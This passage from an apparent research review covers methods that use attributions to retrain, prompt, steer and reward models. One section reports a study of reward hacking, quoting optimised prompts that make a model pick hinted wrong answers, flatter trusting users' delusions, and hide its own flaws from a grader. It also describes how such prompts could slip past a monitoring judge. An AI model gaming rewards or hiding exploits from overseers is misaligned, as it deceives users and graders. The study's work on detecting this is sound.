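In all these tests the expert was a program that read the correct attributions off the correct model. When $R_i^*$ is exactly right, $y - R_i^*$ is the correct model's output for the altered input, so each correction gives the learner the correct output for a new input. To keep the amount of data equal, the researchers gave the version without explanations repeated copies of the original examples, which add no new information. The tests therefore show that correct attributions help more than repeated examples, but not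 that they help more than the same number of ordinary new labels.

One test did use human knowledge. To predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, the researchers turned the phrase "women and children first" into occlusion scores, using a 28-year-old man in second class with no siblings aboard as the baseline. On average over twenty random orderings of the data, models trained with these rough attributions performed better than those trained with CAIPI or with labels alone. The researchers concede that correcting attributions could take an expert longer than labelling more examples.

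### Penalising explanations during training

With access to gradients, someone can put the correction straight into the training objective. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, sets out a loss that he and two colleagues had published the year before under the title *Right for the Right Reasons*:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

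The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. This term grows when the model's output is sensitive to a marked feature. The third term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small.

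The loss discourages reliance on irrelevant features but doesn't require reliance on relevant ones. Ross's reason is that a model can be so confident about an example that no small change to the input would affect its answer, in which case even relevant features should have small gradients.

The penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose. Engineers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation data, but if those data share the training data's flaw, this method favours models that exploit the flaw. Ross recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large.

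One test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with grey patches added to the images. The shade of each patch indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored only 55% on these. Training with a penalty for relying on the patches restored its ordinary accuracy. A second dataset joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so either could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data reduced accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with a penalty for relying on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

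The penalty's benefit might have little to do with which features a person marks. Ross notes that penalising a model's sensitivity to all its inputs can by itself improve performance on new data.

One experiment used small coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore use either rule to tell the classes apart, and without a penalty it always learned the one about the corners. Penalising its reliance on the corners made it switch to the other rule. This took annotations on roughly 1,000 images, or about 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included them.

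The choice of penalised pixels also changed how much data the network needed. With a penalty on everything except the corners, it needed fewer than 100 images to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. With a penalty on the corners, it did worse than an unpenalised network until it had enough data. A general benefit from lower sensitivity would not produce such different results.

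Ross also describes a version that needs no annotations. He trains a model, marks the features it is most sensitive to, trains a second model with a penalty on those features, then repeats the process. On the digits with patches, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits. By the last repetition, the models had begun to use the patches again in some cases. The procedure produces several models that fit the data for different reasons, and an expert has to choose between them.

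### A correction in plant science

Schramowski and colleagues applied a similar penalty to a flaw that nobody had planted. They wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet, from 2,410 images of leaf discs, some from healthy plants and the rest from plants the team had infected. They had both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral ones, which record many narrow bands of light between 380 and 1,010 nanometres.

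The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, where guessing scores 50%. The researchers found this suspicious because the task is hard. They computed heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and found that for infected samples the network relied on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves, so the network could identify the infected samples while making little use of the visible spots.

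A plant biologist judged that the classifier should never rely on the background, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the classifier with the penalty. The new heat maps covered only leaf tissue, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots. These heat maps are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers had used heat maps to choose the strength of the penalty.

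They had no images without the flaw, so they made some by replacing the background of each test image with an average colour. When they averaged over the backgrounds of the training images, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they averaged over whole training images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%. On unaltered images, the original network scored 99% and the corrected one 95%.

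The penalty only partly worked on the colour images. The researchers tried strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They attribute this to the images, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images don't contain. A penalty can stop a network from using a shortcut only if the data contain other information that the network can use to classify the images.

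The tests with replaced backgrounds are good evidence that the corrected hyperspectral network depends less on the gel. But they compare it with an uncorrected network, so they can't show whether marking the background caused the change or whether any penalty of similar strength would have done the same. Training another network with a penalty on randomly chosen regions would test this.

### Right and wrong corrections compared

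Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran that kind of control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as whether the boy has worn out his jeans. Models often answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The common answers in the VQA-CPv2 dataset differ between training and testing, which exposes this problem. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data.

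Two methods had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 percentage points by training models to look at the parts of the photograph that people consider relevant. Both measure how sensitive an answer $a$ is to an image region $v_i$ by summing the gradients of the answer's probability:

$$S(a, v_i) = \bigl(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})\bigr)^{\top}\mathbf{1}.$$

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) penalises a model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from a human ranking. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) penalises a model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises the model when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the most important region.

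Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model with both methods, using four kinds of cue: the human cues, the human cues reversed so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important, random importance values that stayed fixed for each region, and random values redrawn in every pass through the data. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the common answers are the same in training and testing.

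| Training method | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without cues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
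| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Regulariser without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test data, statistical tests found no significant difference between any two versions of HINT, or any two versions of SCR, trained with different kinds of cue. All versions differed significantly from the baseline. The versions also succeeded and failed on mostly the same questions. HINT with human cues agreed with the other HINT versions on about 90% to 92% of test questions, and with the baseline on 84%.

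The researchers attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The baseline had learned which answers were common in the training data. Any extra penalty, sensible or not, interfered with this and lowered training accuracy. Test accuracy rose because different answers were common in the test data, so the model did better by relying less on the ones it had learned. On VQAv2, where those answers were still useful, the same training lowered accuracy.

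The breakdown by question type supports this account. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and HINT with changing random cues raised it to 67.1%. Human cues raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers, which usually require finding and counting objects, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the remaining questions. If the models had learned to use the relevant parts of the image, accuracy on counting questions should have improved far more.

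As a final test, Shrestha and colleagues removed the cues altogether. Their regulariser uses the loss

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0}),$$

where $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, $A$ contains the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong scores. The second term trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one. It contains no information about photographs. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9%, which is better than HINT with human cues and nearly as good as SCR.

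The models' explanations had also changed very little. Among correct answers, 70% from HINT with human cues and 80% from SCR were most sensitive to a region outside the three that people considered most relevant. These were still the lowest figures of any version. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human importance scores rose from 0.01 for the baseline to 0.10 for HINT with human cues, compared with about 0.05 for the random versions. Human cues moved the explanations slightly towards human judgement, but this brought no extra accuracy.

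A model can improve on a held-out test without learning to use the right evidence. VQA-CPv2 was designed to catch models that ignore the photograph, but accuracy on it rose by 8 points while most correct answers still didn't depend on the right part of the photograph. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, since a model that used the photograph should not need to get much worse on its training data. They also recommend synthetic datasets in which the relevant region of every image is known.

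Corrections may not all work this way. Any method that weakens a habit learned in training scores better on VQA-CPv2, so results there are unusually easy to improve by accident. On Ross's coloured images, different masks gave clearly different results. A rise in accuracy alone can't show whether the corrections had to be right, so an experiment also needs a run with deliberately wrong ones.

### When explanations contain something new

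Corrections may also fail to help because the model could have worked out their content from the labels. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) studies this with written explanations of why an example has its label. The system retrieves explanations of earlier training examples and gives them to a language model as extra input, rather than penalising the model's attributions.

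They built an artificial task in which the model sees a list of 20 numbers and must decide whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first two entries are a code that determines which numbers to compare. For example, a list starting with 962 and 1 has the label 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation states which numbers belong to code 962. There were 500 values of the first entry and only ten training examples for each, so the codes were hard to learn from labels alone.

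In this task, adding explanations raised the model's score from about 62% to over 98%, whereas using ten times as many training examples without explanations raised it only to 87%.

The result was different on three established datasets, one for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and two for identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. Across these datasets and several amounts of training data, explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Doubling the training data for one of the relation datasets from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

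Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations help only when several conditions hold. The explanation must make it easier to infer something that the model needs and can't easily get from the input. It must also be relevant to other examples, and the system must be able to find it when a related example comes up. The model must be able to interpret it. Finally, the part that finds explanations and the part that uses them must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it. Hase and Bansal suspect that the established datasets fail at least one of these conditions, but they could not determine which.

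People correct explanations mainly to make a model use the right feature instead of one that is only correlated with it, and a further experiment tested this. Each explanation in the artificial task listed two pairs of numbers, and only one pair determined the label. When both pairs always gave the same answer in training, the model did not learn to prefer the right pair, even with a system that always found the right explanation. It scored about 75% on a test set where the pairs disagreed in half of the examples.

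Ross's coloured images also contained two rules that always agreed in training, but there a penalty on gradients made the network switch rules. This is probably because the penalty directly reduces the network's sensitivity to a feature, whereas a written explanation is an extra input that the model has to learn to use from data that don't distinguish between the two features.

### A newer method for small datasets

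Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that Ross's original penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. They used small datasets and trained 30 networks for each setting. Their main tests had no planted shortcut, so the penalty had less to remove than in the earlier experiments.

Besides unreliable attributions, they blame a conflict during training. The penalties for wrong answers and for wrong explanations can pull the weights in opposite directions, which slows training or leaves the network with a poor compromise.

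Their alternative highlights the relevant part of an image and alternates between two training stages. The first is ordinary training on labels. In the second, the network processes a copy of the image with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and an extra layer learns to make the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the copy. Only this layer changes in the second stage, so no training step has to balance the two goals.

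In one dataset, simple drawings of foxes had triangular heads and drawings of cats had round ones, and the highlights covered a corner of the triangle or part of the circle. To check whether the networks had learned this rule, the researchers removed the bodies and tested the networks on triangles and circles. With 50 training drawings, networks scored 59% when trained on labels alone, 62% with the gradient penalty, and 77% when trained in two stages. With 1,000 drawings, the scores were 85%, 82% and 92%, respectively. When only a tenth of the 1,000 training drawings were foxes, all three methods scored between 82% and 83%.

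Ten networks trained on the same 50 drawings also agreed more often under the two-stage method, giving the same answer 93% of the time on average, compared with 56% when trained from labels alone. This suggests that the highlights narrowed down which rule the networks learned. The two-stage method was also the most accurate on clean test images after training on images with misleading coloured or grey squares, including photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size.

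In their ablation experiments, Tao and Shokri leave out the extra layer or merge the two stages to see which parts of their method matter. Both changes affect the training procedure but not the highlights. A run with highlights in random places would test whether their content matters, which Shrestha and colleagues did test. The triangles and circles are indirect evidence that it does, but they also resemble the blacked-out images the networks saw in training, which may give the two-stage method an advantage.

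Highlights are worth their cost only if they save enough data. Tao and Shokri report that their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images as training on labels alone. They cite prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box on it. If the box is added to the label, each image costs four times as much as one with only a label, so the method saves money only when it needs less than a quarter as many images. Only part of the reported range meets that condition. They also point out that when a misleading feature is already known, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising it.

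### Flaws that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the flaw themselves, so someone knew what to mark. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a flaw to someone who doesn't know about it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a misleading signal to one class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

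To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and checked how often the prediction changed to the class with the signal. They counted a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. This check needs only queries to the model, but someone has to think of the signal first.

When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and looked at images that contained them, attributions highlighted the signal in flawed models. Attributions were unreliable for the blurred background even then. Blur is particularly hard for them to reveal because a heat map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part. On images without the signal, which may be all that an unsuspecting engineer looks at, the methods could not reliably reveal that a model was flawed.

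Attributions also raised false alarms. Even for normal models, the heat maps of tagged images highlighted the tag. The researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare these maps with one that highlights only the tag. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the dataset and method, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. An engineer who trusted such a map would try to correct a flaw that the model didn't have.

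They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median answer for flawed models was 4. Among participants who saw explanations but had not heard about possible misleading signals, the median was 3 for all three types of explanation, so the explanations made them less confident but did not lead them to reject the model.

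Warning the participants helped only those who saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has named. They gave a median of 2, while those who saw heat maps still gave a median of 3. TCAV can only test the concepts users name, so it too depends on someone suspecting the right one.

People seem to do better when they know what a correct explanation would look like. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 survey participants the rule for sorting simple images, then showed them a simulated AI system whose accuracy gradually rose to 100%. Participants' trust rose with accuracy when the system gave no explanations or when its explanations settled on the correct rule. When the explanations settled on a wrong rule, trust did not rise significantly, even though the predictions were the same.

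The sugar beet case shows that explanations can reveal an unsuspected flaw. But the researchers looked closely because 99% accuracy seemed too good to be true. The flaw was then easy to recognise because the gel occupied a separate part of the image and a biologist could say at once that it was the wrong place to look. A flaw that raises accuracy only a little, or that affects the same region as the real evidence, would be much harder to find.

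## Experiments that use attributions to prompt and steer language models

The corrections described so far all involved retraining the model. Customers of a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its prompt, and anyone who runs an open model can also change its activations while it generates text. Researchers report large gains from using attributions to guide both kinds of change. In two studies that compared attributions with randomly chosen words, attributions did better by about three points in one and seven in the other.

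These methods use attributions only to help decide what to change. They don't train the model to produce particular attributions, so nothing pushes the attributions to become misleading. It is less clear whether the attributions contribute much to the gain, because the methods also change other things, such as which examples the model sees.

### Keywords from a smaller model

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example also includes a person's reasoning, which often helps, but someone has to write it. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, replaced the human reasoning with attributions. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

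1. Choose a small open model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, and usually train it further on the task. It stands in for the large model, whose gradients are either unavailable or too expensive to compute.
2. Collect validation examples that the large model gets wrong. Rank them by how confidently the small model gets them wrong, and keep the top ones. The ranking score is $p(\text{wrong label}) - p(\text{right label})$, where $p$ is the small model's probability.
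3. For each example, compute how much each word pushes the small model towards the right label, by default by multiplying the gradient by the input. Keep the five words with the highest scores.
4. Write a sentence that names these words as important clues to the right answer. Insert it between the example and its label, and put the finished examples in the large model's prompt.

The large model then follows the pattern, and lists key words for a new question before answering it.

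Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. With plain solved examples, the two models averaged 56.8% and 60.8% accuracy. Human-written reasoning raised this to 58.0% and 62.9%, and AMPLIFY raised it to 67.2% and 72.7%. The table gives the accuracy on each task for GPT-3.5 and for the small model (GPT-2, trained further on the task) on its own.

| Task | Plain examples | Human reasoning | AMPLIFY | GPT-2 alone |
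|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the sarcastic sentence (Snarks) | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 | 47.2 |
| Judging what caused an event | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 | 55.2 |
| Finding the funny change to a name | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 26.9 |
| Telling valid arguments from fallacies | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| Classifying translation errors | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 | 27.1 |
| Commonsense questions | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 29.1 |
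| Tracking coin flips | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 59.4 |

Keywords helped much less with school mathematics problems, which take several steps to solve. They raised accuracy from 22.7% to 27.4%, while accuracy with human-written reasoning was 43.5%.

The attributions show which words push GPT-2 towards the right label. They don't describe the large model that receives the prompt, and GPT-2 is bad at most of these tasks. On Snarks, a sarcasm task where guessing would score 50%, GPT-2 does slightly worse than guessing even after further training. Before that training it scored only 38.8%, yet the keywords from that version still raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.0% to 88.8%. A model that can't recognise sarcasm is unlikely to have picked out the words that reveal it. The keywords may help for another reason, such as getting the large model to look for clues before it answers.

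The Snarks result is also based on few questions. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 36, which would mean the rise from 75.0% to 91.6% is six more correct answers.

Much of the overall gain seems to come from the choice of examples. When Krishna and colleagues picked examples at random and added keywords as before, the averages were 59.3% and 62.0%, only 2.5 and 1.2 points above plain prompting. Picking the examples with the most faithful explanations raised the averages to 64.3% and 69.7%, but picking the small model's most confident mistakes worked better still.

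The plain prompts contained neither the difficult examples nor the keywords, so the main comparison changes two things at once. Separating their effects would take two further runs, one with the difficult examples and no keywords, and one with random words in place of the keywords, but the paper reports neither.

### Explaining the model itself

In *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) computed attributions directly on the language models instead of on a stand-in. This was possible because the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested random words for comparison.

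One study compared four kinds of explanation. DeepLift passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a baseline, so it needs access to the internals. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs on altered inputs. The other two only require asking the model for the most important keywords or for a three-step explanation in prose. All four explain the correct answer, even when the model originally gave a different one.

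The main test of Mistral-7B covered five datasets and two ways of choosing examples (ones the model had got right, or ones it had got wrong). Averaged over these ten combinations, accuracy was 53.5% with plain examples, 58.0% with AMPLIFY's keywords from BERT, 61.1% with keywords from DeepLift and 65.4% with prose explanations. Each figure comes from a single run, and two of the datasets had fewer than 40 test questions. On the smallest model, Gemma-2B, explanations helped little or not at all on average.

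For the random-word test, the researchers ran each keyword method ten times on Mistral-7B.

| Source of the keywords | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepLift | 57.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 57.5 |
| The model's own list | 57.6 |
| Random words | 54.6 |

The keywords' content therefore seems to matter, whereas random cues worked just as well in the experiments on questions about photographs. But the difference is only about three points, and results on a single dataset typically varied by two to eight points between runs. On Snarks, with examples the model had got right, random words did as well as the others.

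This test didn't include plain examples without keywords, so it can't show how much random words help. It does show how noisy the main results are, since DeepLift averaged 61.1% in the single run but 57.7% over ten runs, some of them on smaller test sets.

The results in the table also give little reason to compute attributions for this purpose. Asking the model for its keywords worked equally well and needs only text, whereas KernelSHAP used 350 altered inputs for each explanation. Bhan and colleagues did not check whether any of the explanations were accurate. They advise caution in interpreting them because they were generated only to improve performance.

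### Steering activations

With access to a model's internals, engineers can also steer it by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it generates text, which changes its behaviour but not its weights. Many steering methods compute this vector by comparing the activations for good and bad answers. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to find the parts of the input that matter most for the choice between the two, and builds the vector from those.

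They start with 50 inputs, each paired with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$. For each input $x$, they measure how strongly the model favours the preferred answer:

$$f(x) = \log P(y_+ \mid x) - \log P(y_- \mid x).$$

Integrated Gradients divides this quantity among the input's tokens (words or pieces of words). For text, the method picks the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the rejected one.

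It then blanks out each group in turn and records how the activations change. Let $h_l(x)$ be the activation at layer $l$ for the last token. The two changes are

$$\delta_l^{+} = h_l(x) - h_l(x \text{ without the helpful tokens}),$$
$$\delta_l^{-} = h_l(x) - h_l(x \text{ without the harmful tokens}).$$

These changes differ from one input to the next. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main direction in which data vary, reduces the 50 helpful changes to one vector $v_l^{+}$ and the 50 harmful ones to another, $v_l^{-}$. The steering vector is $v_l = v_l^{+} - v_l^{-}$. As the model writes, every activation $h$ at layer $l$ becomes

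$$\tilde h = (h + \lambda v_l)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda v_l \rVert}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and the fraction restores the activation's original length to reduce the risk of disturbing unrelated abilities. The attributions are needed only once, to build the vector. On one dataset, the whole preparation took about 96 seconds on a single graphics card, and steering slowed the model by less than 4%.

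On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model answers truthfully, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.2% to 47.4%. The best competing steering method reached 44.6%, and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, reached 40.7%. GrAInS also raised accuracy from 51.2% to 61.0% on Toxigen, a test of toxicity, and from 68.0% to 70.9% on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the text it is given. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 69.3% to 69.2%, while the best competing method on TruthfulQA lowered it to 51.5%.

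The method also works on models that take images. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it reduced the share of answers with invented content from 62% to 51%. On another model, LoRA reduced this share slightly more than the method did.

Nguyen and colleagues also built steering vectors from randomly chosen tokens. The table gives Llama's average accuracy on the three text datasets.

| How the tokens were chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
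|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1 |
| At random | 52.8 |
| Plain gradients | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.8 |

Random tokens account for less than a third of the gain. The paper gives two different Toxigen scores for the unsteered model, and random tokens account for only about a fifth of the gain if the higher score is used. This is better evidence for attributions than either AMPLIFY study offers, because only the choice of tokens changed, and it made a large difference.

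The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this success for Integrated Gradients, because GrAInS only needs the selected tokens to be useful on average. The researchers could also check the result on questions they hadn't used to build the vector. A vector built from Toxigen also lowered the toxicity score of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.18 to 1.15 on a different dataset.

GrAInS needs access to the model's internals, both to compute the attributions and to steer. The researchers note there is no formal guarantee that changing the activations this way will correct the behaviour.

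### Locating the cause of a failure in the prompt

An attribution could also help someone repair a prompt by showing which part of it led to a bad answer. Two papers from 2026 develop tools for explaining outputs, but using them to improve prompts is so far only a possible application.

For text-only models, Rezaee and colleagues train a substitute model to distinguish the target model's real responses from those written by people or other models. The substitute also learns which pieces of a prompt and a response belong together by comparing true pairs with mismatched ones. A small network picks out influential prompt sentences and, once trained, needs no further queries to the target model.

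The researchers describe the result as observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence may score highly because sentences like it usually accompany responses like this one, even if removing it would not change the response. Anyone repairing a prompt would therefore still need to delete or reword the sentence and query the real model again.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* examines failures on standard benchmarks, using small open models and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each failure, the researchers look for the first token at which the answer goes wrong. They then look for an alternative token that puts the answer back on track when substituted at that point. The attribution explains the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens:

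$$\Delta \ell = \ell(t_{\text{wrong}}) - \ell(t_{\text{right}}).$$

They keep only cases where the difference is greater than 1, meaning the model assigns the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

Few failures meet these conditions. The researchers found a usable pair of tokens in 17.0% of failures on tasks where the model acts as an agent, about 20% on coding and instruction-following, and 40.7% on mathematics. In total, roughly 196 of 926 failures had a usable pair, and the attributions were informative for only some of these. The strict conditions make the remaining cases easier to interpret, but they also mean that the method in its current form can't diagnose most failures, including the many wrong answers that don't go wrong at a single word.

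### Optimised prompts that people can read

All these methods first produce an explanation and then use it to change something. Another approach is to let a program improve the prompt by trial and error and then read the resulting prompt. This prompt is the part of the system that changed, so it isn't a post hoc explanation.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied prompt optimisation with flawed rewards. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task as intended. They used GEPA, an existing prompt optimisation method that uses two language models. The executor does the task. The optimiser reads a batch of the executor's answers with their rewards and rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the executor receives with every task. If the new prompt earns a higher reward on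 the same batch, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. It then picks another candidate to improve from those with the best score on at least one validation task. Finally, it returns the prompt with the highest average reward.

The researchers built three environments with exploitable rewards:

- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer, such as a black square next to it. For these questions, only the hinted answer earns the reward.
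- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. If notes on past conversations show that the user trusts AI uncritically, the model earns a reward for agreeing. With sceptical users, it earns a reward for a sensible answer.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases and then list possible flaws in its own answer. The grader sees this list, so the model can earn more by not mentioning any flaws.

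The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three more capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were each used in turn as the optimiser. For comparison, the researchers also trained the executor with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

The prompts often stated the exploit explicitly. One prompt for the black squares included the instruction "If ANY option contains '■', you must select it as the answer". With it, the executor gave the hinted answer every time. A prompt for Targeted Sycophancy described how to recognise trusting users and instructed the executor to confirm their beliefs enthusiastically.

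Biddulph and Carroll examined the test answers in which a model had exploited the reward. They used a language-model judge to check whether the optimised prompt stated the exploit or, for models trained with reinforcement learning, whether the chain of thought did. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels.

The difference between prompts and chains of thought was largest in Word Chain. Among prompts that led to frequent exploitation, the judge found the exploit in 93% when the researchers had told the optimiser to look for exploits, and in 32% when they had not. It found the exploit in only 1% of the chains of thought. In Targeted Sycophancy, among the models that exploited the reward most often, about 45% of chains of thought revealed the exploit. A different judge would have put this closer to 75%, still below the figure for the prompts. The gap was smaller in Hinted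 MMLU because the executor tends to mention the hint whether or not it follows it.

### Deleting the exploit

Once someone finds an exploit in a prompt, they can delete it. The researchers had a language model do this, as a stand-in for a human editor. In Word Chain, the share of answers without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%. The average true reward, a 0-to-1 measure of what the researchers wanted, rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Deletion also reduced exploitation and raised the true reward in the other two environments.

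These results depended partly on telling the editor which exploit to remove. With only a general definition of reward hacking, the editor did about as well in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but in Word Chain exploitation fell only to 43%. The editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the context that every user had asked for a critique. A person would need the same context to recognise the problem.

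Biddulph and Carroll also removed segments of a prompt to see how much they could shorten it without losing reward. This is close to occlusion, but it removes instructions rather than input features, and it helps show which instructions matter. In all three environments, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts still stated the exploit.

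### How far the result extends

In most runs, the optimisers were instructed to look for exploits because they otherwise tended not to suggest them. Without that instruction, only one run in Targeted Sycophancy and one in Word Chain produced exploitation in more than 60% of cases. The 32% figure above comes from a single run.

The researchers also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning first. Chains of thought are least likely to reveal this kind of exploit, and the researchers expect prompts to have no particular advantage when an exploit requires complex reasoning. They tested only one executor. Reinforcement learning earned more reward than any prompt in two of the three environments, although it needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the executor.

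A readable prompt also doesn't describe everything the model does, because it shows only what the optimiser added and not any bad behaviour already in the weights. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticised itself regardless of the prompt, so the optimiser had no reason to write an instruction about it.

### Why the prompts stayed readable

The experiment's design seems to have given no reward for hiding an exploit. GEPA kept or rejected each prompt based only on its task reward. The judge also read the prompts, but its verdict never affected the reward, so a prompt that stated the exploit openly did as well as one that concealed it. Stating it openly probably helped, because the executor had to get the strategy from the text.

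This could change if the verdict influenced which prompts were kept. Prompts can encourage an exploit without stating it, and the researchers found a few that did. One described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from the script more often. Another told the executor to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and it began supporting users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these cases appeared after the editing model had deleted the explicit instruction but kept such phrases.

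Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice these phrases. But if a developer rejected every prompt the judge flagged and kept optimising, the search would favour prompts that work in this indirect way. The judge would then find fewer exploits, even if the executor used them just as often.

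## Experiments that turn attributions into rewards

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the later stages of training a language model. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each answer a single score. If a 200-word answer scores badly, the score doesn't show whether the problem is one false sentence or the tone throughout, so the language model needs many more scored answers to learn what to change.

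Attributions can divide a reward model's score for an answer among the answer's words. They explain the reward model, not the language model that wrote the answer and is being trained. Rewards taken from probes are different, because probes read the activations of the model being trained. Most experiments with divided scores report faster learning or higher rewards. However, the total still comes from the reward model, so it includes any mistakes that model makes.

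### Dividing a score with Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score in four steps:

1. Split the finished answer into units, which can be tokens, phrases found by a grammar parser, or whole sentences.
2. Replace some of the units with blank spaces, ask the reward model to score what remains, and repeat this for different subsets. An empty answer counts as zero.
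3. Compute each unit's Shapley value from these scores.
4. Pay each unit its Shapley value at the token where the unit ends, and mix this with the ordinary reward at the end of the answer.

If $r$ is the score of the whole answer and $T$ its last token, the reward at token $t$ is

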